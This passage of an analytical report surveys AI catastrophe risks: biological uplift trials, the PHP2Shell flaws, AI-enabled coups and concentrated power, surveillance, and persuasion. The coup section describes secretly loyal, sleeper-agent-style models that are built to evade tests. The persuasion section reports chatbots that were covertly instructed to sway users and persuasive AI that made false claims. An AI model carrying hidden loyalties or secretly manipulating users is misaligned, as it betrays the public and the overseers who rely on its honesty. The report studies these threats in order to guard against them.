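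The researchers let half of the participants, chosen at random, use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use language models, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves.

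Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

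The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a huge effect on beginners, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

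The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both the AI group and the internet group named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think less of the help they were getting, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

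Hong and colleagues point out that trained scientists can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, which may be why other studies have found AI useful to experts. If so, AI may first increase the danger from people who already have some training. They are far fewer than the general public, but they are already much closer to being able to carry out an attack.

The trial also left out several obstacles. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. They split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and nobody had to combine the results into a finished project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and supplies and complete the whole project without attracting attention, then turn the virus into a weapon and release it. Much of the work consists of physical experiments, which take time however good the advice is.

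This is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, because the participants used models that are now more than a year old, and today's agents can plan and carry out far longer pieces of work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They mention specialised biology models that make fewer errors, and laboratory automation tools that might replace some of the manual skill the beginners lacked.

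Studies done entirely at a computer can keep up with new models more easily. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people with no scientific background to answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience to do longer coding tasks. This design can measure whether AI gives a beginner an expert's knowledge, but not whether the beginner could then keep a dish of cells alive.

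Officials have started to plan for the possibility that these obstacles will shrink. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus was accidentally released and caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought AI only strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. The exercises assumed that such a virus existed, so they are not evidence that AI could create one. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is sensible either way because it works against natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. Axios mentions another RAND report that proposes nine measures to stop people from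 using AI to make biological weapons, including tighter controls and safeguards.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Computer attacks have fewer physical obstacles because they need no laboratory, and one flaw in a popular program can give an attacker access to millions of machines. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, became a test case for this in the autumn of 2026.

The two flaws, which security researchers named PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could turn them into an attack. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the problem. Earlier in 2026, a team at the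 security company Calif built working attacks with help from AI. It is hard to say how much the AI contributed, but it seems to have helped turn a bug that experts had dismissed as harmless into a serious threat. Other old, unfixed bugs may therefore deserve a second look.

Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, about the flaws, and they spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. Whittaker credits this quiet coordination with preventing a wave of break-ins. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws on their own.

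Once the fixes were public, anyone could study them to learn which flaws they repaired, and a race began between attackers and the people updating their servers. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world.

By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's monitoring network had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 break-ins on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. There was still no public report of a confirmed break-in at a real organisation. One security company had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the statement two days later.

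Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media UK that people were confusing three things: a large number of attempts, an attack that works on one particular server, and an attack that works on many kinds of server. Only the last could have caused the feared disaster. The two flaws were difficult to exploit, and a week of intense effort across the security industry, much of it with AI, had not led to reliable, indiscriminate attacks in the wild. But the head of Trail of Bits, another security company, said it had built an attack that worked against ordinary servers under realistic conditions. The company did not publish the attack. If that claim is right, unpatched servers were safe in late October partly because people who knew how to break into them chose not to do so or to share the method.

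Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and a network with ties to the US government. This looks like a targeted campaign rather than mass exploitation, but only two days earlier there had been no known real victims. On 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another PHP flaw that reopened a similar line of attack. Many servers also run outdated versions of the language, so the danger continued after the October fixes. By early December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims is not enough to answer that question, because the industry's reaction is probably one reason there were so few.

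The people who built the first known working attack wanted the flaws fixed, and the flaws were awkward to exploit. Defenders cannot count on either advantage next time. The PHP Foundation has very little money, and Whittaker notes that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, more flaws will be available to attackers.

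Even a successful mass attack on PHP would have been several steps away from mass death. Someone who takes over a web server usually gets a website and the data behind it. To kill people, the attacker would have to use that access to reach physical systems, such as hospital equipment or a power grid, and do enough damage that repairs came too late to save them. A compromised firewall is more worrying than a compromised website because firewalls separate the internet from an organisation's internal network, where such equipment is more likely to be.

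## Concentrated power

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse. AI that did these jobs as well as people do would remove this check. A small group, or even one person, could then do things that almost everybody else opposed.

The first chance to refuse comes when somebody tries to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side without shooting at each other, so the plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They might capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope nobody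 contradicts them. A few battalions can be enough if the rest of the army stands aside. This almost never works in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that caused such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government. Any large project also depends on cooperation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. A ruler with enough AI workers could replace workers who went on strike, and later even the allies who had helped with the coup.

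In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could enable a coup. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and in some scenarios they also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 they considered these capabilities far beyond existing AI. Software has since come closer to their assumptions than robots have, and no army can yet fight without human soldiers.

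### Open loyalty to a leader

A head of state could demand that government and military AI obey him personally. The demand would sound reasonable, because weapons have never had a built-in check on whether an order is legal, and in the United States the president is commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks that a robot army with no other loyalty would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If machines replace those operators, somebody will have to design the machines to keep within the law themselves.

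For this to end in a coup, the armed forces must already depend on AI that can act without soldiers, and the leader must have persuaded or forced others to accept the chain of command. A war scare could speed up the decision to adopt such systems. Davidson suggests that 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, so the whole army would not have to be automated. A leader could also start with the civil service, using AI to replace officials who might leak information or refuse orders, for instance at an electoral commission. Elected leaders have dismantled checks on their power without AI, as in Venezuela. Davidson considers this kind of coup a more realistic danger in established democracies than a revolt by generals.

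Forethought recommends splitting control of military AI so that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup, buying it from several independent companies, and training it to obey the law. Training it to obey the law is hard because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, also pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law, and that AI that enforced every law might prevent a justified rebellion as well as a coup. Davidson had no settled answer, but he said that a country that automates its army will have decided in advance, perhaps without realizing it, which side the army takes in such a dispute.

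As with other kinds of misuse, better alignment does not remove this danger. If the AI only appeared loyal, the coup could still succeed, and the AI might later get rid of the new ruler.

### Secret loyalty

The head of an AI company has no authority over an army and would have to gain control of it secretly. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow orders. The executive then orders these systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. Eventually the company's AI designs or runs military systems, which turn against the government when the executive gives the order. A senior employee, an official or a foreign spy could try the same, but would have less opportunity.

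Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that putting it into a prominent model would take too much technical work to go unnoticed. If AI did that work, fewer people would be involved, so it would be easier to keep secret. The deception will stay easy to discover only if detection methods improve as fast as methods of hiding it, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

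Davidson himself sees serious obstacles to such a plot. A plotter could not know what tests would exist in five years, and running one on a saved copy of an old model might expose the plot. The model would also have to design hundreds of different military systems that all remained under its control, while contractors and security staff checked the designs. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

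Filan added that an executive who had made an AI deceive everyone else ought to wonder whether it was deceiving the executive too. Davidson was mostly unconvinced. He argued that a company can train a model to pass particular tests far more easily than the model can work out, unaided, how to pass tests it has never seen, so the company could still have good grounds for trusting it. He accepted that a plotter would need to get the AI into the armed forces quickly, and that an executive who feared misalignment would hesitate to do that. That hesitation gives some protection, but only against people who take misalignment seriously.

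Several of the proposed safeguards are quite practical:

- Independent auditors could inspect a model's training data and code as well as its behaviour.
- Companies could keep the staff who train a model from seeing the tests that other staff will use on it.
- An outside body could store a copy of each model for later testing, and use a digital fingerprint to check that the company is really running the same one.
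- Two rival companies' models could audit each other, or one could control a robot while the other had the power to shut it down.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Company executives would get exclusive access almost automatically, while a head of state would have to take it from them. Some versions of this route do not require the armed forces to have adopted AI. The group could use its AI to design and build weapons in secret, or to outmanoeuvre its political opponents. If the army did rely on AI, the group could try to hack that AI.

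This route requires a large lead over everyone else, because otherwise other people could use similar AI to stop the plotters. Forethought gives three reasons why such a lead might appear. The cost of training may drive out all but the richest developers, AI that speeds up AI research may let the first company to have it extend its lead, and a government may merge the leading projects into one. Within a company, fewer employees may have full access to models as the models become more dangerous, but a chief executive might insist on using them without restrictions or monitoring.

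Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough to overthrow a government. That depends on what he calls the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence, such as a handful of automated factories quickly producing unbeatable weapons. A more obvious use of exclusive access would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army, which would mean relying on the first two routes.

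The remedies are to make companies disclose what their unreleased models can do, keep records of who uses them and for what, and share the models' abilities with auditors, legislators and more of the staff. Governments could also use the best hacking systems to repair their own networks before anyone attacks them. A determined leader could cancel many of these measures, but Forethought argues that they would still prevent many attempts to seize power, because many people would try only if an easy opportunity came up. This argument is plausible for company executives, whose staff, customers and regulators can all object, but weaker for a head of state who already controls the regulators.

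### Elections that stop mattering

Hadshar agrees that coups are a serious danger, but gives slower changes more weight than Davidson does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI from large technology companies, and the AI is biased towards candidates those companies like. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the best handouts, and most of them are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and where the country invests. Courts could decay in a similar way if AI replaced the staff who might object, or if judges came to rely on biased AI for information.

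This route depends on human labour losing its value. People who work can strike, and governments need their taxes. If nearly all revenue came from AI companies, a government would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. Norway is a healthy democracy despite its oil, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But by her rough figures, oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, against 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the share is what matters, Norway's example gives little reason to expect the same outcome in a country that gets almost all its revenue from AI.

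Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the strong objection that pensioners and unemployed people already vote, and that democracies do not take away their vote for producing nothing. Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish voting, and she expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth. She worries that people who live on handouts depend on the goodwill of whoever pays them. Pensioners today also live alongside millions of workers who can strike and whose taxes the state needs, so we can infer little from their example about a society with no such workers.

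Many of today's rich and powerful people would also lose influence, so it is less clear why they would let this happen. Hadshar suggests that wars and unemployment may distract them, that the change may be hard to distinguish from ordinary lobbying, and that capital owners may be getting too rich to object. The change could also take a long time. If AI took over office work before robots could do manual work, manual workers might gain bargaining power at first, and they could use those years to strengthen democratic institutions. The slow route is therefore easier to interrupt than a coup, provided people notice it.

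### When concentration becomes a catastrophe

Power is already very unequal, and most inequality is not a global catastrophe. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for the extreme case: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they must use it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The definition does not specify whether it means a majority of a country or of the world, but the paper elsewhere refers to global disempowerment. Concentrated power counts as permanent disempowerment in this report only if it is worldwide as well as extreme and irreversible.

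A coup in even the richest country would leave its ruler far from ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. A large lead in AI could bring a country closer to ruling the world, and a coup in the leading country might make its government more willing to use that lead. Davidson doubts that the United States would try to dominate every other country while power at home stays divided, partly because American companies would compete to sell AI abroad and drive down its price. A dictator could make them all charge the same extortionate price or refuse to sell.

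Permanence is the hardest condition to establish. AI could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. Rival powers defeated Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, whereas a world government would have no rivals. Strikes and uprisings would have little effect on a regime that needed no workers and had an automated army. These are good reasons to expect such a regime to last longer than past dictatorships, but they do not show that it would last forever. Hadshar herself is sceptical of "forever" claims because circumstances may change in ways nobody has imagined.

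A regime could also cause a global catastrophe without being permanent. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, and a world government that killed the same share of people would far exceed the forecasters' threshold of a tenth of humanity. Hadshar worries that people might also die of neglect, if AI destroyed livelihoods in poor countries and rich countries let the people there starve.

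When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". He thought some of the necessary steps were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. Others seemed less likely to him, including an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the plan working. He suggested a probability of about 40% for each of two such steps, which multiply to 16%, and considered this roughly consistent with 10%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a company or a president could stage the coup and the two risks might add up.

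The estimate has no end date, comes from someone who studies this danger professionally, and covers a coup in only one country. Estimating the chance of a permanent global dictatorship would require multiplying it by the chance that the new regime came to dominate the world and the chance that nobody ever removed it, then adding the chance from routes that start elsewhere. Davidson thinks the risk of a leader using AI to entrench himself is greater in China and Russia, where many of the checks on power are already gone.

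### Who controls the leading AI now

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest public models. Forethought found in April 2025 that they were also the only companies that had ever led a well-known test of difficult science questions. The leading group has therefore neither grown nor shrunk to a single company. Control of the hardware is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

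Anthropic set out who controls the company when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two special shares:

- One belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. If most of the founders cannot agree, it follows the way the public votes. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.
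- The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with five seats, one of them empty at the time of the filing. The trustees use it to elect a majority of the board, and it has no end date.

Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warned them that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. The founders can keep their control even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Trading began on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) calls the share offering the largest on record.

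About a dozen people therefore have the final say over one of the most powerful AI companies. Founder control is common among technology companies, though, and here no single founder has control and the trust chooses most of the directors. In the coup scenarios, share votes matter less than who can use the strongest unreleased models without supervision, which a shareholding structure does not determine.

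The US government has also gained influence over the leading models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary system giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. This limits the companies' power, but it also gives the executive branch a way to decide who gets the best AI.

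Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a counterweight to both. The best ones are Chinese and are some months behind the leading public models, and further behind the models that the leading companies have not released. Running many copies also still takes a lot of computing power. This lag matters little while progress is steady, but Forethought warns that it could become an enormous gap if AI began to improve itself much faster.

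### Competition and the danger of spreading AI too widely

The most natural objection is that competition will keep anyone from becoming dominant. It has so far, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it may continue to, for instance if AI does not speed up AI research very much. Competition especially protects against a coup by a company, because a government that buys from several suppliers does not depend on any one of them being honest. Davidson thinks that even two independent companies would provide much of this protection.

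Competition offers much less protection against a head of state, who could buy AI from five companies and make all of it loyal to himself. To prevent this, all the companies would have to refuse, and each would know that a rival might take the contract. Competition also does not stop power from concentrating gradually, since the executives of several companies could hold most of it between them. It is also one reason companies and armies would hurry to replace people with AI.

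*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. However, this might also give access to people who want to commit mass murder. A single developer could guard a dangerous model more easily and would feel less pressure to neglect safety to stay ahead. Davidson is nevertheless more concerned about coups than AI-assisted terrorism. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone, while many want more power, and some of them will control powerful AI anyway. This argument is reasonable for extinction, but weaker for the death of a tenth of humanity.

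The conflict is smaller if AI capabilities can be shared without releasing all of them to the public. Forethought proposes sharing general planning and office skills as widely as possible, but allowing the use of AI to design weapons only under supervision. Where public release is too dangerous, auditors, legislators and several parts of the government would still have access, so that no small group had sole control of a capability. This would not help a country whose leader already controlled its legislature and auditors. 80,000 Hours notes that government supervision could also make it easier for officials to stage a coup, though harder for a company.

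## Control over information

People can refuse to take part in a catastrophe, or try to stop one, only if they know what is happening and can find others who agree with them. AI could help a government or company prevent such resistance by watching people, persuading them, or controlling what they can learn.

Control over information doesn't kill anyone directly, so it is usually a risk factor. It could hide preparations, such as the development of secretly loyal military AI. It could help a regime find its opponents before they organise. It could also leave a society unable to respond to danger. For example, RAND expected communities to isolate themselves from a pandemic, but they can't do that if they don't know about it.

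### Watching people

Cameras can film a whole city, but until recently people had to review the footage. AI now does much of that work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police use of facial recognition in China to find out whether this helps a government keep control. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

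After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras. Forces that bought more of this AI later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. The police evidently believed the technology worked. Testing whether they were right is harder, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Areas with more AI might therefore have more protests even if the AI prevents some.

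The study addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and is outside police control. Weather that usually leads to protests had a smaller effect in areas where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other parts of local government did not reduce the effect of the weather, so the result probably isn't just due to some areas being richer or more modern.

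Beraja and colleagues' findings are good evidence that AI surveillance suppresses local protest, but weaker evidence about whether AI could save a government from a national uprising. The researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Within two years of getting its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including commercial products. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

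Language models may help identify critics who write under false names, which facial recognition cannot do. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities. The researchers removed the names and links, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly. It offered no name for nearly all the rest. The process cost between $1 and $4 per person. A skilled investigator could do the same work in hours, so the main change is the price. Running the agent on a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, which most governments could afford.

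Dissidents would be harder to identify than people who had once published their own names. Lermen and colleagues expect the agent to identify fewer people correctly on real pseudonymous accounts, but to give wrong names about as often as in this test, where it did so for 7% of all profiles. If it correctly named only 10% of a more careful group and still gave wrong names for 7%, about four in ten of its identifications would be wrong. A court should reject such evidence, but a secret police force might still use it, since the fear of a false accusation also keeps people quiet.

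Governments have already begun to use language models in this way. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses them to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it starts. Yeung's *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* adds that the systems in the report predict demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, but people refused by one company's model can still use another. These accounts show that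 officials use the tools but, unlike the facial recognition study, do not measure the effect on dissent.

Surveillance can also be a safeguard. The tools that find a protest organiser could also find a group preparing a biological attack, so a society that banned them entirely would lose some protection against mass murder. The risk of abuse depends a lot on whether courts and legislators can see how the police use these tools.

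### Persuasion in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

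The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI, so evidence about leaflets and posts may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

In these experiments, giving the AI information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Special training also helped. A small, freely available model became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading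 models, when a second AI picked the best of a dozen possible replies. Propagandists can therefore easily acquire persuasive AI without exclusive access to the strongest systems, which also makes it a poor tool for monopolising power.

The more persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages were fewer than 6 claims and 16%. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

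When researchers told a model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter most, and the errors may be a by-product of making so many, perhaps because a model that has to supply 22 facts runs out of true ones. This is somewhat reassuring, since an honest persuader need not lose to a dishonest one, but it does little for listeners, who still hear the false claims.

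*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Practising against the AI helped the debaters narrow the gap but not close it. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

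Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up. AI could also change what people did. After talking to it, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked about something unrelated, while professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence.

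Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the follow-up, after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. The fading matters less to someone who needs support only briefly, such as a party in the last week of an election or plotters on the day of a coup, than to someone who wants to hold power for decades and would have to keep persuading people.

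### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

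Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by about 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero.

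The chatbot had few openings to raise the policy, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more. It mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. The lack of openings only partly explains the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the argument. This is probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

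A company that wanted its chatbot to influence users more would have to slant its answers more heavily, which is easier to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The press soon ridiculed it.

Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could go further than they did, for example by training the model itself to persuade. They tested only one issue, though they chose it because opinions on it should be easy to move. Annoyed users can switch to a competitor's chatbot, which gives companies a reason to hold back, but a government that allowed only one chatbot would have much less reason to do so.

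Propagandists who don't have their own chatbot still have to get people's attention. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. The details in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) show that people still did much of the work. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. However, they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts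 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, help with pitches to editors, and write batches of social media comments. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. The articles did better because they reached the existing audience of a real publication, a tactic that predates AI. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled older ones, with AI making some of the work easier.

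Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* also found that some campaigns relied on mass-produced, low-quality material that hardly anyone engaged with. According to LAist, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters in 2024 that AI helps propagandists write and translate but does not solve their distribution problem. However, OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and more careful operators can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can see what they ask it to write.

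### Deciding what people can learn

Censorship helps propaganda by removing competing information, and AI makes censorship easier because it can judge what a post means as well as which words it contains. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) mentions Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects text to suppress online content and monitors the people who share forbidden material, so one system can remove a warning and identify the person who gave it.

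Chinese language models censor politically sensitive images as well as text, according to the Human Rights Foundation. The newsletter of Human Rights in China reports concern that such restrictions could influence AI systems in other countries (HRIC, 2026). This concern is realistic because the best open-weight models are Chinese, although people who download a model can retrain it.

A chatbot can limit what people learn even where nothing is banned. People who search the web see several sources and may notice that they disagree, but a chatbot often gives them a single answer, and they cannot tell what it left out. Grok's users could see that it kept bringing up South Africa, but a subject it never brought up would have been much harder to notice. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue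 for. This could happen even if every political party had equal access to the models.

People do not yet seem to depend on chatbots for political information. In late September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and fewer than 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues. Velez and colleagues cite these figures from Anthropic, which cover only Claude users. People who use other chatbots may behave differently.

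In a disaster, however, the most important questions may be practical rather than political, such as whether a fever is serious or whether it is safe to go to work during an epidemic. If the few most popular chatbots all gave false reassurance, because of a government order or a shared fault, millions of people could delay protecting themselves at the same time. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this danger because they measured the effect of adding an argument and did not test the effect of leaving out a warning.

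Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for politically slanted changes in the answers. Auditors could also find omissions this way if they knew what to ask about. They would need the freedom to publish their findings, which they would not have in the countries where censorship is worst.

### From individuals to a whole society

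The sceptics have a strong case on persuasion. Most people avoid politics, and those who discuss it with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. Opposing sides can both use AI, so some of their efforts should cancel out. AI also helps people correct false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than the open conversation in their own experiment had on opinion about basic income.

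But that last result depends on the AI being honest. Other research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Presumably it could also talk them out of true suspicions, such as that a company had made its models secretly loyal to its chief executive. If people came to rely on AI to check claims, whoever controlled the AI could mislead them with less chance of being caught.

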